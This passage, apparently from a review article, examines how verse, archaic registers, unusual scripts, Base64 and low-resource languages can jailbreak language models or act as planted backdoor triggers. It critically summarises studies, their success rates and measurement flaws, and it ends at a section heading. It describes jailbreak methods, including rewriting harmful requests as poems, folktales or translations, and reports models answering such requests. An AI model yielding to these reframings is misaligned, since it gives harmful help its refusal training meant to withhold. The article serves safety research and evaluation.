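# Rhyme, meter, register and script as hidden triggers for model misbehavior

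## What it means for the form of a text to trigger misbehavior

A large language model is a program trained to continue text. The companies that release these models train them further to decline some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Whether a model declines can depend on the wording of a request as well as its content. A model may refuse a harmful question in plain English prose but answer the same question written as verse, in an antique style, in a rarely written language or in an unusual script. Someone who can tamper with a model's training can also create this dependence on purpose, so that a particular way of writing triggers a behavior they chose.

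A harmless request shows what stays the same and what changes:

- Prose: How can I bake bread without yeast?
- Couplet: The yeast is gone, and still I wish to bake; / what kind of bread is left for me to make?
- Biblical English: Tell me, I pray thee, how a man may bake bread wherein is no leaven.
- English in Cyrillic letters: Хау кэн ай бэйк брэд уизаут йист?

The content, a question about bread and yeast, is roughly constant. The form includes verse or prose, sentence structure, language, script, and register, which is the variety of a language that suits a setting or period, such as legal, biblical or colloquial English. A restyled prompt is one whose form someone has changed while trying to keep its intent. Rewriting usually changes the content somewhat too. The couplet is about what kind of bread is possible rather than how to bake it, and "leaven" covers more than yeast, so a recipe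 for soda bread answers the first version but arguably not the third. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, turned harmful requests into poems and accepted that this always shifts the meaning a little. Anyone who claims that form alone changed a model's behavior has to account for these changes in meaning.

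### Jailbreaks and backdoors

A model first gains its abilities through pretraining on a very large body of text. Developers then train it to refuse some requests by showing it prompts and responses, with some signal of which responses they prefer. The methods include imitation of good examples, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and training against written principles. As Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues point out in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026), all of these methods work through examples. The model therefore learns refusal from particular cases, and its response to wording unlike any of them depends on how it generalizes.

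A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an unmodified model to answer a request it was trained to refuse, so the attacker needs only a chat window. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes an attacker who wants an answer to a prompt P, sends a modified prompt P′, and succeeds if the response is on topic for P.

A backdoor is a behavior that someone with access to a model plants during training or configuration, and that appears only when a chosen feature, the trigger, is present. The standard example, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) uses in its glossary, is a square of white pixels that makes a poisoned image classifier output the attacker's chosen label. NIST adds that a trigger has to be rare in normal use, because a common one would spoil the model's ordinary performance and make users suspicious. Biblical English would be rare enough in most workplaces to serve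 as a trigger.

When verse jailbreaks an unmodified model, it exploits a gap the developers left unintentionally, and similar forms may well work too. Someone who plants verse as a trigger chooses both the form and the resulting behavior in advance. That behavior need not be a harmful answer; it could be a wrong label or a slanted recommendation. An investigator could not tell which of these had happened from a single transcript of a poem followed by an unsafe answer.

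In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) observed that adversarial and backdoor attacks both exploit a model's sensitivity to features irrelevant to its task. For a classifier that sorts film reviews into favorable and unfavorable, sentiment is relevant and sentence structure is not. In an adversarial attack, the classifier's counterpart of a jailbreak, the attacker keeps the sentiment and varies the sentence structure until the classifier errs. In a backdoor attack, the attacker changes the sentence structure in some of the training data and attaches a chosen label, and the model learns to connect the two. Style suits both attacks because, on the definition that Qi and colleagues adopt, it consists of patterns of word choice and syntax that are independent of meaning, so changing it should not change the correct label.

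In an adversarial experiment, Qi and colleagues used an automatic paraphraser to rewrite texts in the style of Shakespeare, tweets, the Bible, Romantic poetry and song lyrics, with up to 50 queries to the classifier per text. On film reviews, the attack succeeded against three small language models more than 90% of the time. But when annotators read 200 of the successful rewrites, they found that only 49.5% kept the original sentiment, so in about half of them the paraphraser had changed the content as well as the style. On hate speech, the attack succeeded only 31% to 59% of the time. Qi and colleagues guess that this is because abusive words dominate that task and are hard to paraphrase away.

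To refuse correctly, a model must distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and rhyme or script should be irrelevant to that task. This is less clear for some other features of style, such as a threatening tone, which is some evidence of what a person means to do with the answer.

### Writing in a form and asking for a form

Studies of "style" change different things. A prompt can be written in verse, or it can ask in prose for an answer in verse, as in "Write a poem about baking bread without yeast". Bisconti and colleagues studied prompts written in verse. Each of their 20 handwritten prompts is a short poetic scene that ends in an explicit instruction. *When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) studies requested form. It splits existing harmful requests into a core intent and a phrase such as "create a list of", and in its poem condition a prose request comes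 with an instruction to write a poem. *Say It Differently* (Panda and Rai, 2025) uses "linguistic style" to mean emotional tone, and covers eleven tones, including fearful, curious and flattering. Labels in results tables can also mislead. For example, the attack that Wei and colleagues list as "poems" asks for several poems on harmless subjects and for the harmful answer in prose.

One early experiment, by Wei and colleagues, separated the form a prompt is written in from the form it requests for the answer. They tested 32 harmful requests using Base64, a standard encoding that turns data into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The counts below are calculated from the rates they report.

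| Condition | GPT-4, unsafe answers out of 32 | Claude v1.3, unsafe answers out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request, plain answer | 1 | 0 |
| Encoded request only | 3 | 0 |
| Encoded answer only | 2 | 1 |
| Both encoded | 11 | 12 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that encoding the request matters more than encoding the answer. These counts only weakly support that conclusion, although GPT-4 did answer 5 requests when the encoded text came with no instructions at all. The evidence for a jump when both are encoded is much stronger. Their explanation is that the beginning of a model's answer influences whether it goes on to refuse, so an answer that starts in code is less likely to turn into a refusal. If something similar holds for verse, a study whose poems also ask for poems in return would be measuring two effects at once, and the combined effect could be much larger than the sum of the two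 measured separately.

### Two success rates

The usual measure of a jailbreak is the attack success rate:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{harmful requests that receive an answer judged unsafe}}{\text{harmful requests sent}}$$

Most of the difficulty lies in judging the answers. Bisconti and colleagues collected about 60,000, far too many to read, so they used the majority vote of three judge models, which are language models that label answers as safe or unsafe. They checked these labels against human labels on 600 answers. Panda and Rai used one judge, GPT-4.1, and compared it with two human raters on 400 answers. In 6% of these cases, the judge missed an answer that the humans had called unethical, typically one that expressed the harm through rhetoric or subtle persuasion. This is a problem for research on style, because style can affect the judge as well as the model being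 tested.

Wei and colleagues labelled some 5,500 outputs by hand, with a third label, "unclear", for responses that were neither a refusal nor a harmful answer on the topic. In the full Base64 attack, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave an unsafe answer to only 1 of the 32 requests, but it refused just 2. The other 29 responses were unclear because the model mostly could not read the code. A scheme with only two labels would tend to count these responses as safe.

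Judge errors can also produce an effect of form where none exists. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected measured rate as

$$\mathbb{E}(\text{measured rate}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where α is the true share of unsafe answers, TPR is the share of unsafe answers that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of safe answers that it flags by mistake. In their example two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates still come out at 46% and 60%, because the mix of errors differs. The same arithmetic applies to prose and verse. Imagine a true rate of 10% for both, and a judge that catches 90% of unsafe answers but wrongly flags 2% of safe answers to prose and 20% of safe answers to verse (the numbers are invented). The study would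 report about 11% for prose and 27% for verse, with no difference at all in the model's behavior.

The number of attempts matters just as much. If each try has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 tries will succeed about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues reached 83% on Llama 2 7B Chat without a jailbreak, by sampling 50 answers to each plain harmful request at a high randomness setting. Panda and Rai report increases of up to 57 percentage points from emotional tone, but they appear to count a request as answered if any of the eleven tones got through. On one benchmark, their natural-sounding rewrites succeed 36% of the time on average across 16 models, while no single tone averages above 14%. Bisconti and colleagues, by contrast, made only one attempt per prompt.

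Backdoor research needs a different quantity, the trigger success rate:

$$\text{trigger success rate} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs on which the poisoned model gives the attacker's output}}{\text{triggered inputs tested}}$$

Papers often call this attack success rate as well. Qi and colleagues use the name in both senses, a page apart, and report figures above 90% for each. Counting successes for a classifier doesn't require a judge, because the attacker chose the target label in advance and the output can be compared with it directly. Qi and colleagues leave out test items whose correct label is already the target, so that ordinary correct answers don't count as successes. They also report accuracy on unmodified inputs, because a backdoor that ruined normal performance would soon be noticed. A high trigger success rate means that the backdoor was planted successfully, but it doesn't measure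 how an unmodified model would treat the same form.

### Four accounts of the effect

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why refusal training fails, and most later work on form starts from them. The first, competing objectives, arises because developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. For example, a prompt can tell the model to open its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. The model follows this harmless-looking instruction, and a refusal then becomes an unlikely continuation. When the researchers changed the required opening to a plain "Hello!", GPT-4's rate of unsafe answers fell from 22% to 6%. The second, mismatched generalization, occurs when a model's abilities extend to inputs that its refusal training does not reach. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does,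 so a model may understand a request in some form without having learned to refuse it in that form. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) adds that safety training, which uses comparatively little data, tends to overfit to the patterns in that data. On this view, a gap can open as models improve. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow Base64 instructions, while GPT-4 could, with fewer safeguards than it had in plain English. Mismatched generalization best fits cases where the request itself is written in an unusual form. Asking for an answer in a particular form also involves competing objectives, since developers train models to obey instructions like "write a poem". Wei and colleagues had no access to the training data of the models they tested, so their support for both ideas is indirect.

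Researchers have four explanations for why a text's form might trigger misbehavior. Refusal training may not generalize to the form, a failure called mismatched generalization. The model may have learned to treat the form as a cue to answer, because its ordinary training data paired the form with harmless requests. Someone may have deliberately planted the form as a backdoor trigger. Or the form itself may have little effect, and the misbehavior may come from something that changes along with it, such as the loss of explicit words that usually set off a refusal.

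All of these can be true of the same model. Its developers may have trained it on few refusals of requests written in verse and many helpful answers to people who wanted poems. A request in verse may also leave out the words that would reveal it as harmful, and a poisoned dataset may have added a trigger.

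## Verse and the view that refusal training covers only familiar prose

Poetry is a good test of mismatched generalization because models understand it fairly well. A model that fails to refuse a request in Base64 may not have understood the request, but this is less likely with a poem. If refusal training consists mostly of blunt requests in prose, a model may learn to refuse requests based on their phrasing rather than their purpose, and then answer a harmful poem despite understanding it.

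The best evidence for this comes from a study of adversarial poetry by Bisconti and colleagues at Icaro Lab, an Italian group that combines AI research with the humanities. They tested 25 models from nine companies with two quite different sets of poems.

### Two sets of poems

The researchers wrote the first set of 20 poems themselves, in English and Italian. Piercosma Bisconti, the first author, told eWeek for its article *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks* that the results might be understated "because we are bad poets". The poems were about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation of people and loss of control over AI systems. The researchers have not released them, but they published a harmless stand-in with the same structure, in which a few rhymed lines about a baker's oven lead to a request for instructions on making a layer cake.

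The second set started from AILuminate, a benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. It has 1,200 harmful prompts, spread evenly over 12 categories such as privacy violations, hate and violent crime. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, rewrote every prompt as a poem in a single pass. It was given five of the handwritten poems as examples of style and told to preserve the original request without making it more harmful. The researchers then removed the poems that had moved into a different category of harm, which were under 1% of the total. This check would miss a poem that changed the request but stayed in the same category.

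Each model received every benchmark prompt once in prose and once in verse, with the company's default safety settings and no follow-up messages. The same judges assessed both versions, so the results compare the original prompts directly with their verse rewrites. The table of results for the handwritten poems has no prose column, so it doesn't allow the same comparison.

### Results

The 20 handwritten poems had an average attack success rate of 62%, or 310 unsafe answers out of 500. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe answer to all 20 poems, and GPT-5 nano to none. The least successful poem worked on 24% of the models, and the two most successful each worked on 84%.

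On the benchmark, the average rate rose from 8.08% in prose to 43.07% in verse. The averages for each company were as follows.

| Company | Models tested | Prose, % unsafe | Verse, % unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3 | 9.9 | 72.0 |
| Mistral AI | 3 | 21.9 | 70.7 |
| Google | 3 | 8.9 | 65.8 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 2 | 6.3 | 62.2 |
| Moonshot AI | 2 | 6.1 | 52.2 |
| Meta | 2 | 8.3 | 46.5 |
| xAI | 2 | 11.9 | 35.0 |
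| OpenAI | 5 | 1.8 | 8.7 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 2.1 | 5.2 |

The text and tables in Bisconti and colleagues' paper disagree in places. In the text, they put the Claude models at 45% to 55% on the handwritten poems, but the table lists 45%, 35% and 10%. They also count 13 models above 70%, but the table has 12. The tables are more reliable, since averaging the rows for individual models gives the overall averages.

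The most quoted result is that verse raised success rates "up to 18 times". That figure comes from one model, Qwen3 Max, whose rate rose from 2.93% to 55.44%, a ratio of 18.9. The next highest ratio is about 11, for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and the ratio of the two overall averages is 5.3. In their introduction, the researchers instead write "up to three times", which matches none of these ratios. Ratios are a poor summary because they mostly reflect how low a model's rate started. Gpt-oss-120b rose from only 0.8% to 8.9%, while Mistral's Magistral Medium increased only 3.4 times but reached 77%, the highest rate of any model.

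Claude Haiku 4.5 became slightly safer when prompts were in verse. Its rate of unsafe answers fell from 2.27% to 0.60%, or from about 27 answers to about 7, which is probably more than chance. The paper concludes that verse weakens refusal in every model family, and Haiku's drop doesn't contradict this if families are judged by their averages, because Anthropic's average still rose by three points. But "universal", in the paper's title, is too strong. The seven smallest changes, none larger than nine points, were all in OpenAI and Anthropic models, while the rates for the other 18 models rose by between 18 and 68 points.

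The strongest evidence for the view that refusal training covers only familiar prose is that a model's safety in prose is a poor guide to its safety in verse. Qwen3 Max, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini all gave unsafe answers to between 2% and 3% of the prose prompts, but when the requests were rewritten in verse, their rates were 55%, 0.6% and 4% respectively. Much of what Qwen3 Max had learned about refusing did not carry over to the rewritten requests.

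The rise also appeared for every kind of harm. It was largest for privacy violations, from 8% to 53%, and smallest for sexual content, from 12% to 37%. If developers had only neglected a few topics, the rise would probably have been sharp for some kinds of harm and close to zero for others.

### From the results to an explanation

To explain the results, Bisconti and colleagues suppose that safety mechanisms depend on features concentrated in ordinary prose, and only loosely on what the user is trying to obtain. On this account, condensed metaphor, rhythm and unusual narrative framing move a request away from the features that trigger a refusal, but the model can still interpret it. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on folktales, adds a claim this explanation depends on, that poetry is abundant in pretraining data but scarce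 in safety training data.

The lab has also described the process with an analogy. A model represents a text as a point on a map with thousands of dimensions, safety mechanisms are alarms in certain regions of the map, and a poem reaches the same destination by a route that avoids the alarms. The 2025 study measured only prompts and answers, not what happened inside the models.

The explanation has two weak points. First, its claim about training data is only a reasonable guess, because the researchers had no access to the commercial models' refusal training. The same results could arise if models had learned from ordinary training to treat a poem as a sign of a harmless request. Second, results varied between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic also train their models from examples, but their models mostly kept refusing. Perhaps these companies included verse or other odd styles in refusal training,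 trained on a wider range of requests in general, or ran additional filters by default. The study can't distinguish these possibilities. It therefore supports only the weaker view that *some* refusal training covers little beyond familiar prose, and that this is largely avoidable.

Bisconti and colleagues also compare verse with the jailbreak techniques that MLCommons tested. Those techniques raised the rate of unsafe answers by about 20 percentage points, from 20% to 40%, while verse raised it by 35 points. But MLCommons used a different evaluator, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not match its thresholds. The comparison suggests that verse is comparable in effect to deliberate jailbreaks, but it is too rough to show which is more effective.

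### Problems with the measurements

The handwritten poems are much weaker evidence than their 62% average suggests. There are only 20 of them, so each one moves a model's score by five percentage points. Grok 4 gave 7 unsafe answers, a measured rate of 35%, but that result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 59%. A table caption calls the set the "Top 20". If the researchers picked the best poems from a longer list, the average is inflated, but they do not describe any such selection. They also give no separate results for the Italian poems, so a reader can't tell whether the language mattered.

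The missing prose baseline is more serious. Without it, we can't tell how many of the 310 unsafe answers the models would have given if the requests had been in prose. In an appendix, Sorokoletova and colleagues, from the same lab, describe a test in which they gave Qwen3-14B, an open model, 20 pairs of poems and prose prompts on the same four subjects and labelled the answers by hand. The model gave 7 unsafe answers to the poems and 6 to the prose. They don't state whether these were the original 20 poems, and 20 pairs on one model is very little data. But the result shows that a high rate of unsafe answers on a small set of poems need not mean that verse raised the rate.

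The obvious concern with the converted benchmark is that its three judge models might be lenient toward their own answers, since all three were also among the 25 models tested. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote the poems. In verse, each judge scored lower than the models most closely related to it, as such leniency would predict. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 68%, while the other DeepSeek models scored 72% and 77%. In prose, however, DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than those two, so there is no consistent sign of favoritism. The majority vote also limits the effect of any bias, since one biased judge can only decide a case when the other two disagree.

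Judge error is unlikely to explain most of the overall rise. If the true rate were 8% in both forms and the judges caught every unsafe answer, they would have to wrongly flag about 38% of the safe answers in verse to reach 43%. Bisconti and colleagues report strong agreement between the judges and human raters, but they give no figure for it, and they describe the human sample both as 600 answers and as 5% of the total, which would be about 3,000. Even so, errors on that scale would be hard to overlook. Sorokoletova and colleagues partially replicated the result by running the benchmark on Qwen3-14B, with people checking the judges' labels. Unsafe answers rose from 125 out of 1,197 in prose (10.4%) to 563 out of 1,200 in verse (46.9%). This replication is not independent, because it comes from the same lab and uses the same kind of poems.

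The researchers call their rates a probable lower bound, partly because their judges rated answers to the prose prompts less severely than MLCommons's evaluator did. But that doesn't show the judges were also lenient toward answers to verse, and the researchers cite evidence that judge models tend to overstate the share of unsafe answers.

### How much of the effect is due to verse

If the rise is real, rewriting the prompts as poems caused it, but that rewriting changes several things at once. Although Bisconti and colleagues describe style as the only thing they manipulated, they also say the handwritten poems express each request "through metaphor, imagery, or narrative framing rather than direct operational phrasing". The study includes no plainly worded poems in strict meter and no prose full of metaphor, so it can't separate the effect of verse from the effect of indirect wording. The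 researchers list this as a limitation.

Sorokoletova and colleagues published the instructions they used to convert the same benchmark with the same model. Under these instructions, the converter had to disguise the request within the poem as well as write in verse. The 2025 study may have used somewhat different instructions, since its description mentions only faithful rewriting in verse. But if its poems also disguised the requests, part of the rise from 8% to 43% is due to disguise. The poems also averaged 3.3 times the length of the prose. The instructions required the poems to request answers that don't rhyme, so the experiment did not also test requests for answers in verse. In later work, the same group removed devices such as rhyme one by one and found that no single device was decisive.

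João Queiroz, a researcher in linguistics and the arts in Brazil, makes a similar criticism from literary theory. In *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025), he objects that the study treats "poetry" as a single property, when meter, rhyme, line breaks, parallelism and figures of speech can vary separately. He also objects that the study uses language models as both converters and judges, and that it withholds the poems, which prevents others from checking them.

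Despite its title, Queiroz's paper only proposes an experiment and reports no results. Researchers would write prompts in the established Portuguese meters, with lines of seven to twelve syllables, and vary where the stresses fall and how adjacent vowels are treated. This is difficult because Portuguese scansion is partly a matter of interpretation, and one reader may count nine syllables in a line where another counts ten. Queiroz suspects that models are weaker in Portuguese because developers have given them fewer safety examples in that language, but he presents this as an open question.

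His most interesting suggestion is that if refusal fails because a text is far from ordinary instructions, experimental prose in the manner of Gertrude Stein or James Joyce should work as well as verse. It might even work better, since it lacks the line breaks and rhymes that make a poem easy to recognize. If such prose did work, that would be evidence against any special role for verse, but it would fit the broader view that refusal training covers only familiar writing.

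### Folktales and the models of 2026

The lab next moved to prose, though its folktale study did not test style alone. Bisconti and colleagues wrote 40 short cyberpunk stories containing harmful material and asked models to analyze each plot using a scheme by Vladimir Propp, a folklorist who broke Russian folktales down into a fixed sequence of functions, such as a villain's misdeed or the hero's return home. They tested the same 25 models plus Gemini 3 Pro. The average success rate was 71.3%, with individual models ranging from 33% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3 Max and Llama 4 Scout.

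The experiment doesn't establish that stories are even more effective than poems, because the requests differ from those in the poems. There is again no prose baseline, although the researchers had predicted that the stories would do better than direct requests and ordinary fiction. The reporting is also unclear. Several table captions refer to the ten best-performing prompts, yet those tables give the same overall average as the table for all 40. A rate of 94% is also impossible with exactly one scored answer to each of 40 stories, so some answers must be missing or some stories must have been run more than once.

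The folktale prompts also require a literary analysis, which gives the model a reason to restate whatever the story contains. This introduces competing objectives, the other cause of failure that Wei and colleagues proposed. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that both causes probably operate in both attacks. The added task may explain why the models that best resisted verse did much worse here. GPT-5 went from 10% on the handwritten poems to 43% on the stories, and GPT-5 nano from 0% to 38%. Their resistance to poems apparently did not come from a general ability to detect harmful purposes in literary writing.

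No one seems to have published a rerun of the verse experiment on frontier models released in 2026, so its percentages describe models from 2025. The closest work is *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, from the same lab. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) again started from AILuminate prompts and tested 31 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They rewrote the prompts in five styles other than verse: cyberpunk tales, bureaucratic language, fragmented texts that need interpretation, archaic theological debate and stream of consciousness. The original prompts succeeded 3.84% of the time, and the rewrites succeeded between 36.8% and 64.7% of the time.

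The judges in this study were told to label an answer unsafe whenever they were uncertain. That could inflate the figures for the rewrites more than those for the originals, because a rambling interpretation of a strange text is harder to classify than a plain refusal. Each rewrite also comes with an analytical task, as in the folktale study, so the benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of style. Still, the results suggest that the gap between familiar and unfamiliar requests persisted into the spring of 2026. Companies also still differed, with Anthropic's models at 17% on the rewrites and several other companies' models above 65%. The stream-of-consciousness rewrites, which are the closest to what Queiroz had in mind, were the least successful of the five kinds, though still far more successful than the originals.

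### Whether larger models are easier to fool with verse

The Base64 results suggested that a gap in refusal can open as models become more capable. Similarly, Bisconti and colleagues report that smaller models consistently refused verse more often than larger models in the same family. The table below shows their results for seven families. Most of the companies that make these models don't publish model sizes, so the size order relies partly on product names and prices.

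| Family, smaller to larger | Handwritten poems, % unsafe | Benchmark in verse, % unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5: nano, mini, full | 0, 5, 10 | 1.5, 3.7, 6.1 |
| Claude: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 | 10, 45, 35 | 0.6, 9.7, 5.5 |
| Gemini 2.5: Flash-Lite, Flash, Pro | 75, 90, 100 | 64.8, 65.8, 66.7 |
| Qwen3: 32B, Max | 70, 90 | 69.1, 55.4 |
| gpt-oss: 20B, 120B | 65, 50 | 23.3, 8.9 |
| Llama 4: Scout, Maverick | 70, 70 | 49.6, 43.4 |
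| Grok 4: Fast, full | 45, 35 | 35.6, 34.4 |

GPT-5 fits the claim well. Its three models differ by only one poem each on the handwritten poems, which is too little to be meaningful, but on the benchmark they gave about 18, 45 and 74 unsafe answers out of 1,200. Claude fits in part, since Haiku is the safest, and Gemini's rates on the benchmark are nearly flat. Gpt-oss and Llama 4 show the opposite pattern, and Qwen3's pattern reverses between the two sets of poems. The researchers list Grok as another example of their pattern, yet the smaller Grok model did slightly worse on both sets. It is therefore wrong to say that the pattern holds "consistently", and "often" is about the strongest word the data support.

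For the families where the smaller model does refuse more, the researchers suggest three explanations. Small models may be too poor at reading metaphor to recover the harmful request, or they may refuse by default when an input looks strange. Large models may focus so much on the literary side of a prompt that they give less weight to safety. If small models are failing to understand the request, they would look safer than they are, because a scheme with two labels counts a misunderstanding as safe, as it would have with Base64. The researchers' examples of safe answers include a reply that discusses the poem as a general metaphor without providing anything harmful.

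The folktale results slightly support the idea that small models misread poems. The stories spell out more of the harmful material, so models need less skill with metaphor to understand them, and the advantage of small models mostly disappears. The averages are 66% for small models and 72% for both medium and large ones. But the stories also differ from the poems in many other ways, so this could have another cause. In the 2026 benchmark, the order within the Claude family is reversed, with Haiku 4.5 at 25.5%, Opus 4.6 at 15.6% and Sonnet 4.6 at 9.2%. Haiku is the oldest of the three, however, so the difference could be due to age rather than size.

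Size may matter less than how a company trains its models. Within each of the seven families in the table, models differ by at most about 14 points on the benchmark in verse, while company averages differ by as much as 67 points. Kimi K2 and Kimi K2 Thinking, a version trained to reason before answering, are about the same size, but their rates were 65% and 39%.

A control with harmless poems would help to separate the explanations. Researchers could give small and large models poems like the one about the layer cake and count how often each model answers the question, misses it or refuses. If small models can't understand the poems, they should often miss the question. If they tend to refuse any unusual input, they should also refuse the harmless poems, which would be over-refusal. If they do neither but still refuse the harmful poems, their refusal training has probably generalized to verse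 better than that of the larger models.

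## Low-resource languages, archaic registers and unusual scripts

Mismatched generalization should affect languages as well as verse. Most refusal training examples are in English, so a model could know enough Yoruba to answer questions in it without having learned to refuse harmful ones. Low-resource languages, which have little text in the model's training data, are the most exposed to this problem.

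A translated request can be as blunt as the original, so there is less reason than with a poem to suspect that metaphor hid the harmful purpose from the model. But a model that reads verse well may read Igbo badly, so a harmless answer may show only that the model didn't understand the request.

### Early results

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used machine translation to put harmful English requests into other languages. GPT-4's rate of unsafe answers rose from under 1% in English to 79% in low-resource languages. The 79% counts a request as answered if it got through in any of several languages. In Zulu, the most effective single language, the rate was about 53%. In high-resource languages it stayed below 15%, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies.

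*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng et al., 2024) distinguishes attackers who deliberately choose a language to bypass safeguards from people who bypass them unintentionally by writing in their own language. It found that prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to produce harmful content as prompts in high-resource ones.

### African languages in 2026

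More recent work checks whether the model understood the request, which makes the results less uniform. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) assembled 400 explicitly harmful requests in English, more than half of them newly written about Nigerian situations. They produced versions in Yoruba and in Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English. Native speakers scored the responses of six models separately for harm and understanding. The published rates are based on a 30% sample, or 120 responses per model in each language.

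| Model | Harmful answers, % (English, Yoruba, Pidgin) | Refused, % | Understood, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 18, 41, 23 | 47, 1, 37 | 50, 72, 55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16, 31, 31 | 38, 0, 36 | 74, 31, 68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34, 11, 46 | 21, 0, 8 | 82, 8, 50 |
| Qwen3 32B | 13, 1, 28 | 34, 1, 27 | 99, 8, 87 |
| Aya 101 | 60, 25, 48 | 5, 0, 4 | 68, 28, 52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13, 6, 12 | 69, 55, 67 | 98, 92, 98 |

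Attack success rose for four of the six models in Pidgin but for only two in Yoruba, although the abstract says it rose for most models in the Nigerian languages. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B gave fewer harmful answers in Yoruba because they understood almost nothing, and Llama sometimes repeated the prompt instead of answering.

GPT-4o mini in Yoruba is the clearest case of mismatched generalization. It understood 72% of the requests, but its refusals fell from 47% to 1% and its harmful answers rose from 18% to 41%. (The table also has it understanding Yoruba better than English, which is hard to believe. The annotators probably scored many of its English refusals as showing no understanding.)

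In Pidgin, Llama 3.3 70B refused about as often as it did in English, but the harmful share of its other responses rose from 26% to 48%. In English, the model often responded safely to harmful requests without refusing them, and this milder form of caution seems to have carried over to Pidgin less well than refusal did.

Gemini 2.0 Flash understood 92% of the Yoruba requests and still refused 55%, with no rise in harmful answers. As with verse, at least one company's training mostly remained effective, so scarce data does not make the gap unavoidable.

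### Measuring an action instead of an answer

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested ten models that had a tool for fetching web pages. It gave them 296 harmful requests, each containing the address of a page that would help, and recorded whether the model fetched the page. This measure doesn't depend on anyone judging text. On average, the models fetched the page for 46.9% of the requests in English and 67.4% in six other languages: Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

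The researchers also tried harmless requests, to check whether the models fetch more pages in other languages whatever the request. The four commercial models, two from Anthropic and one each from Google and OpenAI, fetched pages for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo. For harmful requests, the rate rose from 39% in English to 73% in Igbo.

Poor understanding could account for part of that rise, because a model that misses the harmful purpose will treat the request as harmless. In a separate test, the researchers asked models to state the goal of each request in English. The commercial models and two mid-sized open models did so correctly for 60% to 95% of requests in the four lower-resource languages. If the commercial models had failed to understand 40% of the harmful Igbo requests, fetched pages for those at the 95% rate for harmless requests, and treated the rest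 as they did in English, they would have fetched pages for about 61% of the harmful requests. The measured rate was 73%, so some of the rise probably comes from requests the models did understand.

The researchers measured how often a model's answer was harmful once it had a page. These rates are high even in English because every page contains direct help, so they aren't comparable with rates from ordinary chat. For requests that the commercial models had also accepted in English, the harmful share rose from 45% in English to between 66% and 84% in the other languages. For four small open models, the average fell from 64% in English to 53% in the lower-resource languages. These models could state the goal of 99% of English requests but only 10% to 48% of those in the lower-resource languages, so the fall isn't good evidence that they were safer. When the researchers set aside copyright requests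 and separated the rest by understanding, harm was roughly level for requests that the small models understood (68% in English, 71% in the lower-resource languages) but fell from 64% to 54% for those they didn't.

As with Base64, a low rate in a language that a model reads badly may rise as the model improves. Most of the models in these two studies date from 2024 and 2025, and neither study shows how the strongest current models behave.

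### Evidence from inside the models

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked at internal states instead of answers. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, or vector. The researchers took the average vector for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for safe ones. They call the result the English refusal direction, because earlier research linked such a direction to refusing. They then computed the same difference in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili and asked how much of the English direction it contained:

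$$\text{retained share} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\ell}}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%$$

Here $r_{\text{en}}$ is the English difference and $r_{\ell}$ is the difference in language $\ell$. A share of 100% would mean that harmful prompts in the other language shift the model's state along the English direction as far as English ones do. Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the share was below 10% for 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and sometimes negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

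This result could mean that refusal is tied to English, or that small models barely understand Twi. Oppong and colleagues argue against the second explanation because literal translations and culturally adapted versions of the prompts produce nearly identical shifts, which suggests to them that the models have encoded the concepts. But both versions are in the same language, and the researchers compared both with the same safe prompts, so the shifts could match even if the models understood little of either. Without a test of understanding or any record of the models' answers, the result only weakly supports mismatched generalization.

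### Translation errors, weak judges and incoherent answers

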